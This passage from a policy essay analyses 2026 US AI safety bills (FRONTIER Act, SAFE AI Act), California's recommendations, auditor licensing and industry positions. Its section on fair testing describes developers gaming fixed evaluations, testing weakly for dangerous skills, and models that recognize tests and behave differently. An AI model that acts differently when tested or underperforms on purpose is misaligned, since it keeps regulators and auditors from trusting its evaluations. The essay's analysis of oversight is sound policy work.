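None of the three federal proposals has become law. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee session on it in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan still listed the bill as pending that month (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, members of both parties might introduce a bill by mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee announced her own framework (Law360,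 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), which suggests that her party hadn't settled on one plan.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and outside checks. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That sounds like a safety case, but "homework" could mean either a sound argument or a completed form, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

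The recommendations California published the day before include baseline standards, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, so he won't have to decide whether to sign the resulting bill. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill.

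### Can officials run a fair test?

Developers can game a fixed test. A company that knows the questions can train its model to refuse those requests but still answer similar ones. It can also test for a dangerous skill without trying hard to bring it out. Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Outside testers can respond by keeping their methods secret, changing them often and examining versions of the model without its usual safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would help a little, because an assessor would lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. A company could still learn an assessor's habits over several years.

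In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely. They say regulators should closely oversee how companies apply these principles and urgently build up their own expertise, and that the rules should probably become more specific over time. They warn that specific rules can go out of date and lead to box-ticking, while broad principles leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce.

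The advice to regulate through principles applies while people understand the risks poorly, safety practices are new, and developers know best how to improve them. These conditions won't end at the same time for every danger. Testers can watch a model break into a practice network, so a legislature might soon write a specific rule about cyberattacks. For biological weapons, where even a large trial can be inconclusive, it might keep a broad duty and require a safety case. If the legislature waited until it could measure every danger well, it would leave cyberattacks without a specific limit in the meantime.

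Principles need skilled officials even more than rules do, because someone has to judge whether a company's approach is reasonable. Supporters of licensing hope outside assessors will supply that skill. But an Under Secretary who can't evaluate a model would still have to decide whether an assessor's plan for evaluating models is adequate. This is close to what Power called the "control of control", and it could fail in the same way if the department checked an assessor's procedures but not whether those procedures had found anything. The FRONTIER Act would provide expert panels to advise on licenses. The department could also give every assessor the same model with a hidden flaw and see which of them found it.

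Officials might also abuse a power to block models, for example by blocking one from a company that had criticized the president. A 45-day suspension of a model that earns $1 billion a year would cost its developer about $123 million, and a rival could win its customers in that time. The FRONTIER Act would limit this danger by requiring written reasons, conditions for lifting the order, court review and reports to Congress. It would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Since the administration has already held up releases using criteria it hasn't specified, companies might have more protection under the bill than they have now.

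Court review is less useful when an order expires before the judges rule. The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the assessors, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could both pressure its assessor and act against its product. Congress could give the licensing to a more independent body, but that body would face the same shortage of experts.

### Which companies have supported stronger rules

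The September audit laws tested whether industry critics wanted better rules or fewer. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to the patchwork of rules.

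The group had already called outside audits premature because auditors had no agreed methods, yet it opposed two laws that would help decide who is competent to audit. Someone who sincerely wanted a single national standard could have taken both positions. But auditing can't develop if every attempt to develop it is rejected as premature.

OpenAI's support is better evidence that it wants stronger rules, because it backed state laws that had already passed as well as a federal standard that might never be adopted. The evidence is still limited, because California's laws create auditors without requiring every frontier developer to hire one, and the leading companies can afford audits more easily than newer competitors can.

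A company's position on state laws may reveal more about its motives than its position on audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that many in the industry have wanted Congress to override state rules. Some conservatives object, and Representative Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter". The FRONTIER Act would combine audits with an override aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A company could support the act because it wants the audits, or because it wants to escape state laws and expects the Commerce Department to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further, so a company that endorsed it would be accepting federal rules without getting relief from state ones.

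Safety advocates have also had to weigh the FRONTIER Act's audits against its override of state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft but called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Purser credited its audits and its narrower override. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

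That omission matters especially for audits, because an employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that the company has hidden a test. But the bill is stronger than California's law on incident reports. It would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included ARI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). The groups also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have promised this, but the FRONTIER Act would bar states from exceeding federal standards on transparency, audits and incident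 reports.
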